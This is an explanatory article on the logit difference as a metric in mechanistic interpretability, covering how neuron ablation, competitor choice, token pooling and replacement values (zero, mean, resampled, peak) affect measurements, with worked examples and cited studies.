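# The logit difference as a measure of how silencing neurons changes a model's choice between two answers

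## What the gap between two logits measures, and what silencing a neuron does to it

The logit difference measures how strongly a language model prefers one possible answer to another. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by its internal workings. Researchers use it mainly to find which parts of a model matter for a given answer. They run the model on a prompt and subtract the logit of a particular wrong answer from the logit of the right one. Then they switch off some of the model's neurons, run the same prompt again and see whether the difference has shrunk.

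A standard test prompt is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Most people would finish it with "Mary", and most language models do too. The obvious wrong answer is "John", the only other name. How strongly does the model favour "Mary" over "John", and how much of that preference depends on any one neuron?

### From logits to odds

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text it computes one number for every token in its vocabulary, often tens of thousands of numbers or more. These are the logits, raw scores for what might come next. A higher logit makes a token a likelier continuation, but logits can be negative and do not sum to anything in particular, so it takes one more step to get probabilities out of them. That step is the softmax function, which raises e to the power of every logit and divides each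 result by the total. For a token A with logit zA, in a vocabulary of V tokens,

pA = exp(zA) / (exp(z1) + exp(z2) + … + exp(zV))

The denominator is a nuisance, because it involves every token in the vocabulary, including thousands that have no bearing on Mary or John. But all tokens share it, so dividing one probability by another makes it disappear:

pA / pB = exp(zA) / exp(zB) = exp(zA − zB)

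Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

log(pA / pB) = zA − zB

The gap between two logits is therefore the logarithm of the odds between the two answers. Some papers call it the margin, and some compute it from log-probabilities instead of logits, which gives the same number.

Suppose Mary has a logit of 5.0 and John a logit of 3.0. The gap is 2, so the odds are exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, in Mary's favour. If Mary and John were the only possible continuations, Mary's probability would be 7.4 / 8.4, or 0.88. In practice, other tokens also have some probability. If theirs totalled 0.5, Mary would have a probability of 0.44 and John 0.06, and the gap would still be 2.

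| Gap | Odds of A against B | Probability of A if only A and B were possible |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 to 7.4 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.88 |
| 3.5 | 33 to 1 | 0.97 |

Adding 10 to every logit in the vocabulary raises Mary to 15.0 and John to 13.0, but the gap between them stays at 2.0. The probabilities also stay the same, because the numerator and denominator of the softmax both grow by a factor of exp(10). In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give this as a reason to be wary of using a single logit as a measure. Its baseline is arbitrary, and a part of the model that raises many logits together can look important when it has little to do with the choice. Subtracting one logit from the other removes anything added equally to both.

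The sign of the gap shows which answer leads, and its size shows by how much. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) studied whether a large gap also means that the model has good evidence for its answer, using models that take images as well as text. In one task, the open model Qwen 2.5 7B had to judge which of two patches had the higher contrast, and the researchers varied how obvious the right answer was. Among images of equal difficulty, the model was more often right when the gap was larger. When it got an easy image wrong, the gap tended to be small. Both results would be expected if the gap tracked an internal estimate of the evidence, though the full pattern did not appear in more complex visual reasoning.

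The same experiments also showed a bias against the answer "below" in a task about size. On the fitted curve, the model would choose "below" only about 12.5% of the time when the image favoured neither answer. The gap therefore measures the model's preference, which can have sources other than evidence.

### How one neuron moves the gap

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model passes a vector from layer to layer. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for this kind of work, the vector is a list of 768 numbers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's initial vector and the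 outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward block), which works on each position separately.

At the top of the stack the model turns the finished vector, x, into logits. Every token in the vocabulary has an output direction u, a vector of the same length as x, and the token's logit is the dot product x·u: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The gap is then

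zA − zB = x·uA − x·uB = x·(uA − uB)

Because x is the sum of the vectors that components add to the residual stream, the gap is also a sum, with one term for each component.

An MLP's share of that sum comes from its neurons. Each neuron has an activation a, a number that changes with the prompt, and an output vector w, which is fixed after training. The neuron adds a × w to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers, or about 37,000 in all. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) uses the same definition for models that combine images and text, and *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) uses it for models of protein sequences. In both papers, an MLP's output is the sum of a × w over its neurons.

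Where the activation comes from depends on the design. GPT-2 uses a single input vector per neuron, but Llama, Gemma and many other recent models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe the calculation. The neuron takes the dot product of the (rescaled) residual stream with each of its two input vectors. One of the results, the gate, goes through a curve that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squeezes strongly negative ones to nearly zero. The activation is the outcome multiplied by the other dot product:

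a = Swish(w_gate·x) × (w_in·x)

Here x is the residual stream as it enters the MLP, and Swish is the activation function (Gemma uses a close relative). If the gate is near zero, the neuron has almost no effect. If the gate is large, the other factor can still have either sign, so the same neuron may add its output vector on one prompt and subtract it on another. The output vector alone therefore doesn't determine whether a gated neuron moves the gap toward Mary.

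Putting the pieces together, one neuron's contribution to the gap between A and B is

a × w·(uA − uB)

A neuron with an activation of 2.5 whose output vector has a dot product of 0.3 with Mary's direction and −0.1 with John's contributes 2.5 × (0.3 − (−0.1)) = 1.0 to the gap. If the whole gap is 2, the odds without this neuron would fall from 7.4 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1. On a prompt where its activation was −2.5, it would lower the gap by 1.0 instead. If its dot product with John's direction were also 0.3, then at an activation of 2.5 it would raise both logits by 0.75 and contribute nothing to the gap. It might still do something useful, such as making a name likely as the next word, but it would not affect the choice between these two names.

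Heimersheim and Nanda argue for similar reasons that the gap is a natural unit for transformers. Suppose, as in their example, that a component always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. In the milk sentence, this widens the gap in Mary's favor by exactly 1, whatever the rest of the model does. The effect on Mary's probability, however, depends on how large the gap already was. If there are only two possible answers, raising the gap by 2 increases her probability from 0.50 to 0.88 when the two logits start equal, but only from 0.98 to just under 1.00 when hers starts 4 higher.

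For simplicity, the contribution formula for now leaves out the normalisation step that rescales the residual stream just before the logits. It also leaves out the later layers, which take the neuron's output as part of their input and can pass its influence on to the logits indirectly.

A more basic doubt is whether single neurons are worth studying at all. As Gerstner and Schütze recount, critics have argued that the concepts a model works with correspond to directions spread over many neurons, and much of the field has turned to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations in terms of such directions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a description of a model's computation in terms of MLP neurons needs no more parts than one in terms of sparse autoencoders. That makes neurons a workable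 unit for tracing what a model does. The measurement does not depend on how this dispute is resolved, since a neuron that stands for no nameable concept still adds a definite amount to the gap.

### Silencing

The main reason to switch a neuron off, rather than rely on the formula for its contribution, is that the formula covers only the direct route from the neuron to the logits. When the model runs without the neuron, every later component can respond to its absence, so the new gap reflects both the direct effect and those responses. The neuron's activation isn't a good substitute either, because a neuron could be highly active on every sentence about shops and make no difference to which name comes next.

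Silencing a neuron, or ablating it, means replacing its activation with a value that does not depend on the current prompt. The network's structure and weights stay the same, and the rest of the model runs as usual. The simplest replacement value is zero, which removes the term a × w from the sum. Another common choice is the neuron's average activation over many prompts, which can give quite different results from zero.

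### Where the measurement comes from

In a study of gender bias, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) measured something very close to a change in the logit gap before the metric had its present form. Given "The nurse said that", one of their GPT-2 models gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, and they used the ratio of the two, 0.14, as the measure of bias. They defined the effect of a change as the new ratio divided by the old one, minus 1. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1, an effect of 92.6. The logit gap between "she" and "he" fell from 1.97 to −2.57, and this fall of 4.54 is the logarithm of 1 + 92.6. The conversion works for any single prompt but not for averages, and Vig and colleagues averaged their effect over 2,873 prompts, so a few prompts with enormous ratios could dominate the result.

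In their experiments on neurons, Vig and colleagues kept the prompt about the nurse and set a neuron to the value it takes when the prompt is about a man. This is now called patching, and it differs from silencing as the term is used here. They also used "neuron" to mean one coordinate of a layer's whole representation of a word. Their logic still applies to silencing, and they took it from the statistics of medical trials. A trial has to compare groups because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug, but a researcher can run a model twice on the same prompt and change only the neuron.

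The logit difference became a standard metric through the milk sentence and others like it. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small finds the indirect object, the person who receives something, in sentences that name two people and then repeat the giver's name. They generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects, and chose single-token names so that each had one logit. Over 100,000 sentences, the gap between the right name and the repeated one averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases. The right name's probability averaged only 49%, so much of the remaining probability must have gone to tokens that are neither name. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) studied the same task in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and translate a gap of 3.5 into odds of about 33 to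 1.

Wang and colleagues used the gap to sort attention heads, rather than neurons, by what they contribute. For three heads in the last layers, they replaced the heads' direct output to the logits with what the heads produce on sentences about three unrelated names, and the gap dropped sharply. The same replacement for two other heads widened the gap, which means that those heads had been reducing the model's preference for the right answer. A group of 26 heads retained 87% of the original gap when the researchers knocked out all the others. They largely left MLPs alone. In early trials, the model still did the task well when they removed any single MLP except the first, but it failed when they removed all the later MLPs together.

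*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task, partly because GPT-2 small gets some of the sentences wrong. Its accuracy there is 79.7%, far below 99.3%, presumably because a correct completion has to beat every other token and not only the other name. The logit difference is also used well beyond this task. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared it with alternatives and recommended it, in part because it detects components that work against the right answer, which probability can miss.

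Current work also applies the logit difference to neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measures how the gap responds to interventions on groups of 12 MLP neurons in small open models. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports the equivalent gap between log-probabilities, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. In one experiment, amplifying a set of neurons moved the gap by 7.20 nats, which changes the odds by a factor of more than 1,300.

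For the milk sentence, we first run the model on the prompt and subtract John's logit from Mary's to get the clean gap, m0. We then run the model on the same prompt with the chosen neurons silenced and subtract the same two logits to get the new gap, m. The effect of silencing is Δ = m0 − m. If the gap falls from 2.0 to 1.0, the effect is 1.0. A positive effect means that silencing the neurons weakened the model's preference for Mary, and a negative effect means that silencing them strengthened it.

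## Choosing the two answers and the point where the gap is read

The milk sentence has only one obvious competitor. Most questions have many wrong answers, and silencing a neuron can change the gap between the right answer and one of them but not another. Suppose silencing a neuron lowers the logits of "Paris" and "Lyon" by 1 each and leaves "London" unchanged. The gap between Paris and Lyon stays the same, while the gap between Paris and London falls by 1. Both results are correct, because the neuron raises the logits of French cities, and the gap shows this only when Paris is compared with a city outside France.

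### Three kinds of competitor

The simplest competitor is a particular word the researcher names in advance. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) uses short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them. Both receive an invitation to a gala, and the story ends with one character's name and the words "feels very". The gap is the logit of "excited" minus the logit of "nervous". A pair like this isolates one distinction, so the result is easy to interpret. But if silencing some neurons made "tired" the most likely next word, the gap between "excited" and "nervous" might not change.

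For multiple-choice questions, a common competitor to the correct answer is the wrong option with the highest logit. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir, 2026) uses it for medical questions. The gap between the two options shows how close the model is to an error. But the competitor may be a drug in one question and a diagnosis in the next, so a mean effect over many questions doesn't show which distinction the neuron helps the model make.

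Sometimes several words count as the same kind of answer. For film reviews that end with "This movie is", Tigges and colleagues averaged the logits of five positive words (great, amazing, awesome, good and perfect) and subtracted the average for five negative ones (terrible, awful, bad, horrible and disgusting). The result then depends less on the logit of any one word. However, an average gives an unlikely word as much weight as a likely one. For example, if the logits are 5 for "great", 1 for "amazing", and 3 for both "bad" and "terrible", both averages are 3 and the gap is 0, yet the model is 3.8 times as likely to write one of the positive words as one of the negative ones. If silencing a neuron changed the logits of "great" and "amazing" to 3 each, the model would be equally likely to write a positive or a negative word, but the gap would still be 0.

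*Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses the right answer's logit alone in some runs on two tasks that have more than one wrong answer. This avoids having to choose a wrong answer to compare against, but it brings back the arbitrary baseline that Heimersheim and Nanda warn about.

### When another wrong option takes the lead

Shreyas and colleagues identify the highest-scoring wrong option once, on the unmodified model, and keep it as the competitor after silencing. Because silencing can change which wrong option scores highest, they may underestimate the fall in the gap but can't overestimate it.

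To see why, call the right answer y and the strongest wrong option on the clean run k. The clean gap is

m0 = zy − zk

Write z′ for the logits after silencing. The gap with the fixed competitor, and the right answer's true lead over the wrong options, are

m_fixed = z′y − z′k

m_true = z′y − (the highest z′ among the wrong options)

Since k is itself one of the wrong options, the highest logit among them is at least z′k. So m_true is at most m_fixed, and subtracting both from m0 gives

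m0 − m_true ≥ m0 − m_fixed

The left side is the true fall and the right side is the measured one. They are equal if k is still the strongest wrong option. Otherwise, the measured fall is too small by the difference between the new strongest wrong option's logit and k's.

| Option | Clean logit | Logit after silencing |
|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| C | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| D | 1.0 | 1.0 |

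In this example B is the competitor, and the gap falls from 2.0 to 1.2, an effect of 0.8. But C has overtaken both B and A, so the right answer's true lead has fallen by 2.2, from 2.0 to −0.2. The two falls differ by 1.4, which is C's advantage over B. A researcher who looked only at the fixed gap would conclude that the model still prefers A, when it now prefers C. If silencing widens the gap instead, the same inequality means the measured rise is an upper bound on the true rise.

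The bound depends on the competitor being the strongest wrong option before silencing. Suppose D were the competitor, and silencing left A at 5.0, B at 3.8 and C at 3.5 but raised D to 4.5. The gap between A and D would fall by 4.5, from 5.0 to 0.5, while A's lead over its strongest rival would fall by 1.5, from 2.0 to 0.5. The gap to a competitor named in advance can therefore overstate or understate the damage.

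The alternative is to choose the strongest rival again after the intervention. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) defines the margin this way for a model that classifies aircraft photographs. Blurring selected regions of the photographs lowered the margin by 4.91 on average and the right class's logit by 4.50, so the strongest rival's logit must have risen by about 0.41 on average. We can't tell from these averages whether the old rival rose or a new one took its place. With a fixed rival, the gap measures the same distinction before and after silencing, and it remains a simple difference between two output directions. With four options, recording all four logits takes almost no extra work and allows both calculations.

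### Several spellings of one answer

Many models have separate tokens for "2" and for "2" with a space in front. Both mean the same thing, so a gap that uses only one of them can miss part of the answer's support. The usual remedy is to combine the logits by log-sum-exp:

Z2 = log(exp(z of "2") + exp(z of " 2") + …)

Because exp(z) is proportional to a token's probability, this sums the probabilities of all the spellings and converts the total back into a logit. Z2 − Z3 is then the log odds of writing 2 in any form against 3 in any form. If "2" has a logit of 4.0 and " 2" a logit of 1.0, while "3" and " 3" both have 3.7, the unspaced tokens alone give a gap of 0.3 in favour of 2, but the pooled logits are 4.05 and 4.39, a gap of 0.34 in favour of 3. Adding the raw logits would be wrong because it multiplies the probabilities.

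*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that combining tokens such as "a" and "A" changed a model's top answer in many cases. The spelling mattered less in *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026), in which Guo, Zhang and colleagues scored reading-comprehension options with and without a leading space on three Qwen3 models. The same option won both ways on 96% to 98% of passages.

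### A gap between two options out of three

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, pool spellings this way in a study of how a model handles descriptions of pain and pleasure. They asked Gemma-2-9B-it, an open model from Google, to choose 1, 2 or 3 in a game where each number earns that many points. Some prompts add that choosing 3 will cause a momentary feeling of pain, and others that choosing 2 will cause pleasure. The intensity is either a number from 1 to 10 or a phrase such as "very mild". Before looking inside the model, they sampled its answers:

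| Condition | Chose 1 | Chose 2 | Chose 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points only | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Pain on 3, as a number | 4 | 494 | 0 |
| Pain on 3, in words | 4 | 393 | 2 |
| Pleasure on 2, as a number | 7 | 486 | 4 |
| Pleasure on 2, in words | 2 | 1 | 397 |

Their gap is the pooled logit of 2 minus the pooled logit of 3, read at the end of the prompt. It leaves out option 1. This is harmless for describing ordinary behaviour, because the unmodified model chose option 1 in only 17 of 1,844 clear answers. It is riskier when researchers change activations, because an intervention could raise option 1's logit above the other two without changing the gap.

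Option 1 could also help with interpretation. A wider gap between 2 and 3 might come from a fall in the logit of 3 or a rise in the logit of 2, and the gap alone doesn't show which. Option 1 also gains on 3 in the first case, but not in the second.

Bianco and Shiller mostly steered the model instead of silencing parts of it. They took the average activation on pleasure prompts minus the average on pain prompts, scaled this difference to length 1, and added multiples of it to the residual stream at the last token. They examined the first 16 of the model's 42 layers, numbered from 0. At layer 15, the clean gap of 1.25 rose to 2.19 at a strength of +200 and fell to −0.31 at −200. Strengths between −2 and 2 had almost no effect. As a check, they steered along the difference between the output directions of 2 and 3, which moved the gap by +49.8 at +200 and −59.2 at −200.

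The effect also varied by site. At layer 13 it reversed, and a strength of +200 lowered the gap by 0.69. Of the two late sites compared, the attention output of layer 14 gave the larger effect, with maximum shifts of +2.00 and −2.19. The direction does influence the choice, but only at strengths that may push the model's activations far from normal.

Bianco and Shiller also tested individual attention heads in layer 14. When they overwrote all 16 heads with average activations, the gap was 1.375 for pleasure and 1.188 for pain, a difference of 0.188. Overwriting only head 2 or only head 3 produced a difference of 0.063, and overwriting head 0 or head 1 produced none. Ablating head 2 raised the gap by 0.063, while ablating all 16 heads lowered it by 0.063, or 5% of its clean value. They conclude that the influence is spread over many heads, which may be right, but these results support it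 only weakly. Every gap in the head-level tests is a multiple of 1/16, so an effect of 0.063 is probably a single rounding step, and the results have no uncertainty intervals.

They also converted the gap into the probability of 2 when only 2 and 3 are possible. At layer 15, this probability had a correlation of 0.94 with steering strength, but the probability of "2" among all tokens had a correlation of only 0.20. For head 2, the correlations were 0.88 and −0.23. Steering that favoured 2 over 3 therefore did not reliably make the model more likely to answer 2. Some probability must have moved to or from other tokens, possibly including option 1.

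### Option letters and their order

In many tests, the model answers with a letter instead of the answer itself, and models can favor some letters over others. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-3 gave "A" the highest probability under both orders of the same list. The logit difference between "A" and "B" doesn't distinguish such a preference from knowledge of the answer.

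Swapping the options roughly separates the model's preference for the right answer's content from its preference for a letter. Suppose the content preference adds c to the gap in favour of the right answer, and a preference for the letter A over B adds b when the right answer is A and subtracts b when it is B. The gap is then c + b in one order and c − b in the other. If these gaps are 2.0 and 0.6, c is their average, 1.3, and b is half their difference, 0.7. The same calculation works for the effects of silencing neurons. For a neuron that only promotes the letter A, the effect might be +0.5 in the first order and −0.5 in the second, which average to zero. With only the first order, the neuron would seem to help the model find the right answer. The calculation assumes that the two preferences add up, which may not be exactly true. With four options, four rotations of the list put every option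 under every letter once.

Bianco and Shiller kept the order fixed, with pain always on 3 and pleasure always on 2. They suggest that future work vary the order or replace the digits with neutral symbols.

### When the first token is not the answer

Researchers usually read the gap at the point where the model is about to write its first token. This works for Mary and John, but if "New York" and "New Delhi" both begin with the token "New", the gap is zero even when the model is more likely to give one answer than the other. The shared token can be just a space. Guo and colleagues tested a scoring prompt whose options were five ratings with a leading space. On all seven models, every option began with the same space token, so all five ratings had the same first-token score.

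A fuller method scores the whole answer by adding the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The difference between two such totals is again a log odds. However, one answer can be the beginning of another, as "1" is of "17" in a model that writes digits separately. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers, multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability that the model stops there, so that no two candidates overlap. The study also measures the probability that a model writes a valid number at all. When the range ran up to 30, this probability varied from 0.211 to nearly 1 across the instruction-tuned setups kept for analysis.

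The gap itself contains no such warning. If "A" and "B" have probabilities of 0.00004 and 0.00001, the gap is the same as if they had 0.8 and 0.2. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, measured how often a model's most probable first token was a valid option letter. They then started the reply for the model with the words "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and measured again. On MMLU, a test of general and professional knowledge, the results were:

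| Model | Valid first token | Valid first token with the reply started |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 61.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% |

A reply can begin with a valid option letter that isn't the model's answer. Cappelletti and colleagues give the example "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is only an article. This mismatch also affects scores. When they compared only the option letters, Gemma-2-9B chose correctly on 33.9% of MMLU questions, and on 72.1% once they had written the start of its reply for it.

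Guo and colleagues used a prompt that quotes a multiple-choice question and asks how many of 100 readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted answers. On 118 of 120 prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable first token was a letter, because the model was about to answer the quoted question instead. The five numbers together had a median probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. Across three Qwen3 models, the resulting forecasts did no better than chance at predicting whether a reader had answered correctly. Beginning the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised their AUC to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

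A gap can still be useful when the two answers have a low total probability. In another of their tests, models judged whether a proposed answer to a trivia question was true. The median combined probability of "True" and "False" was at most 5 × 10⁻⁸, yet comparing the two separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.86. A low total probability is therefore a reason to check the gap, but only comparing the gap with what it should predict can show whether it is usable.

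How often the scores and the written answer disagree depends on the setup. In the reading-comprehension task, whenever Guo and colleagues could identify the written answer, it matched the option with the highest score. In Yavuz's experiment on pairs such as Scar and Simba, the gap reversed in 28 of 32 cases, and the written answer began with the new name in 26. Anyone who starts the reply for the model should do so in both the clean and the silenced run, and check each time that the model is still about to write one of the options.

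### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the first token of the reply may have little to do with which answer they choose. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin their solutions to maths problems with different tokens. In the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B-it, the most likely first token had an average probability of 0.995 and the twentieth most likely about 3 × 10⁻⁷, a logit difference of about 15. Its solutions were nearly as likely to be correct when they began with the unlikely token as with the likely one. In the base version, which had no instruction tuning, accuracy fell from 70% to 55%.

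The gap therefore has to be read after the reasoning, and there are two ways to do this. One is to save the reasoning from the clean run, give the same text to the model with the neurons silenced, and read the gap where the answer begins. This measures what the neurons contribute to the answer once the reasoning is in place. If the text already ends with "so it must be B", silencing the neurons may barely change the gap, even if they were essential in reaching that conclusion.

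The other way is to let the silenced model write its own reasoning. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) does this with models that say in their reasoning that they may be under test. It holds the chosen neurons at average values while the model reads the prompt, reasons and answers. The result includes any effect that silencing has through the written text. But the clean and silenced runs now end in different texts, and if the model samples its words at random, the texts could differ even without silencing. Estimating the effect then takes many samples per prompt, including repeated clean runs for comparison.

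### Which prompts to keep

Researchers often drop prompts on which the unmodified model does badly. Tigges and colleagues removed 17% of the phrases in a film-review test so that the model classified all the rest correctly, and Shreyas and colleagues measured the gap only on questions the model answered correctly. This makes sense because a fall in the preference for the right answer is hard to interpret if the model had no such preference to begin with.

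Keeping only correctly answered prompts also biases the measured effect of silencing a neuron. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to the gap on half the prompts and subtracts 1 on the other half, while the rest of the model always contributes 0.5. The clean gaps are then 1.5 and −0.5. Over all prompts, silencing the neuron has an average effect of zero. Among correctly answered prompts, silencing it always lowers the gap by 1, because the rule has removed every prompt on which the neuron lowered the gap. Accuracy has a similar bias, since it starts at 100% on the remaining prompts and any disturbance can only lower it.

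Requiring a minimum clean gap, such as 1, makes an average of relative effects more stable. An effect of 0.2 is 10% of a clean gap of 2.0 but 200% of a clean gap of 0.1, so a few near-ties can dominate the average. But near-ties are also where a small effect is enough to reverse the preference, so excluding them makes flips seem rarer than they are.

Comparing models adds another problem, because each model gets different questions right. Limiting the comparison to questions that all the models answer correctly solves this, but leaves an easier set. Any rule for choosing prompts should use only the clean run, because choosing them by their gap after silencing would select on the result that the experiment is meant to measure.

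## Choosing what to put in place of the neuron's activation

The number that replaces a silenced neuron's activation can decide whether the neuron looks important. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.5 on the milk sentence, and each unit of activation adds 0.3 logits to the gap between Mary and John. By the contribution formula, replacing the activation with a value v lowers the gap by

Δ = (2.5 − v) × 0.3

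With v at zero, the effect is 0.75. If the neuron's average over many similar sentences is 2.4 and v is that average, the effect is 0.03. The two numbers don't contradict each other. The neuron adds 0.72 logits on a typical sentence of this kind and another 0.03 on this one. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, makes the same split for heads. For a neuron with activation a, average ā and g logits of gap per unit of activation, it is

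a × g = ā × g + (a − ā) × g

Setting a neuron's activation to zero removes all of it, while replacing it with its average across prompts removes only the current prompt's deviation from that average. The two methods give similar results when the average is close to zero. They differ most for a neuron whose activation is large and hardly changes from prompt to prompt.

### Zero

Setting the activation to zero shows what the model does when the neuron contributes nothing. It needs no reference data, so everyone who zeroes the same neuron inserts the same value. But Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, point out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for the model.

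Zero is an ordinary value for many MLP neurons, because their activation is close to zero whenever the gate is nearly closed. But some neurons are never near zero on the kind of prompt under study. If such a neuron is set to zero, later layers lose an input that is always present on these prompts, and they may behave in ways they never do on a real sentence. The logit difference could then fall because of this general disruption, even if the neuron had nothing to do with which name is right.

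### The average over a reference set

Mean ablation replaces the neuron's activation with its average over a set of reference prompts. It measures the effect of the activation on this prompt differing from that average, so the result depends on which reference prompts are used. If the neuron above averages 2.4 on sentences about giving and 0.3 on ordinary web text, replacing its activation with the web-text average has an effect of 0.66, nearly as much as zeroing it. That effect includes whatever the neuron contributes to every sentence about giving.

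The reference set should leave out the prompt under test. Yavuz included it in a first pilot and then switched to a separate set. If the test prompt is one of ten reference prompts, it moves the average a tenth of the way towards the clean activation, which shrinks the direct effect by 10%.

An average can also be a value that the neuron never takes. If a neuron is at 0 on half the prompts and at 5 on the other half, its average is 2.5, a value that later layers have never received from it.

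Replacing a neuron's activation with its mean can have a very large effect when the activation varies with the input. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) tested a model on sudoku boards where each of two cells had only one possible digit. On average over 1,000 boards, mean-ablating the neuron or neurons tied to one cell lowered the logit of that cell's correct digit by 11.4 and raised the other cell's by 0.66, so the logit difference between the two moves fell by about 12.

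For open-ended tasks, a suitable reference set can be hard to build. *Thinking Sparks!*, for example, used maths problems that differed in length, subject and stage of reasoning. In a pilot, averaging five heads linked to reasoning lowered a model's score on a maths competition test from about 60 to about 50, and averaging five heads from a comparison group did the same. The researchers chose zeroing instead, partly because averaging did not separate the groups. This is a weak reason, since the two groups may have mattered equally. Choosing a replacement because it shows an expected difference biases the experiment towards finding that difference.

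### A value from another prompt

Resampling replaces the neuron's activation with the one it takes on another prompt, usually drawn at random. The neuron really does take the inserted value, so resampling avoids the problem of the 2.5 above. On the direct route, the average effect over many draws equals the effect of mean ablation, because the average of (a − v) × g is (a − ā) × g. A single draw can be far from this average, so resampling needs many draws per prompt.

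A realistic replacement value for one neuron can still produce an unrealistic combination of activations, because the rest of the layer keeps its values from the original prompt. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that this is nearly unavoidable because the other neurons in a layer almost determine the value of any one of them. They suggest testing instead whether the damage comes from deleting information or from inserting false information, which they call spoofing.

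In one of their examples, a model must tell two inputs apart and relies entirely on one component to do it. If the component's information is deleted, a sensible model gives each answer a probability of one half. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the model gives the wrong answer a probability close to one. If the logit difference is normally 4, deletion brings it to 0 and the other input's value brings it to −4. The second change is twice as large as the first, though the component is the same.

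Patching uses this second kind of replacement on purpose. For the milk sentence, the activation could come from "John and Mary went to the store. Mary gave a bottle of milk to", which differs only in who gives the milk. The change in logit difference then measures how much the neuron contributes to telling the two prompts apart. Anything the neuron does equally on both, such as marking that a name comes next, is not measured. However, the new value may actively favour John, so the result does not measure the effect of simply removing the neuron.

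Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They gave four open models pairs of statements, one true and one false, and measured the gap between "True" and "False". Let a be a neuron's activation on one statement and c the midpoint between its activations on the two. The dose of a replacement v is

dose = (v − c) / (a − c)

On the dose scale, the neuron's clean activation is 1, its activation on the other statement is −1, and the midpoint between them is 0. Suppose the neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. On the true statement, replacing the activation with the average, 2, is a dose of 0 and removes exactly the difference between the two statements. Setting the activation to zero is a dose of −2, which is further towards "False" than the neuron's activation on the false statement.

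For another pair, the same neuron might be at 2.6 and 2.4. Replacing its activation with the average of 2 is then a dose of −5, and replacing it with zero is a dose of −25. These doses are extreme only relative to the small difference within the pair, since the average moves the activation by just 0.6, from 2.6 to 2. But a researcher who applies one constant to many prompts removes the signal from some and reverses it in others.

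Replacing a neuron's activation with its value from the opposite statement can greatly reduce the logit difference. When Ahmad and colleagues did this to a single neuron in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the sum of the two statements' logit differences in favour of the right answer fell from 7.78 to 3.67. If the logit difference changes in proportion to the change in activation, setting the neuron to the midpoint of its two values would have caused about half of that fall.

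### The most frequent value and the least harmful one

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed peak ablation. They sort a neuron's activations into narrow bins and replace each activation with the midpoint of the fullest bin, the peak. The idea is that a neuron has a resting level and departs from it when the input contains something relevant, so setting it to the peak shows what happens when it stays at rest. A neuron at 0 on 60% of prompts and at 5 on the others would have an average of 2 but a peak of 0, so peak ablation would change nothing on the first 60%.

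They tested the method by silencing randomly chosen neurons inside attention heads. For Mistral 7B, which predicted 60.1% of next tokens correctly when intact, accuracy fell as follows:

| Replacement | Half the attention neurons silenced | 90% silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent value | 51.3% | 11.7% |
| Average | 49.7% | 10.8% |
| Zero | 48.0% | 9.5% |
| Value from random tokens | 26.1% | 7.4% |

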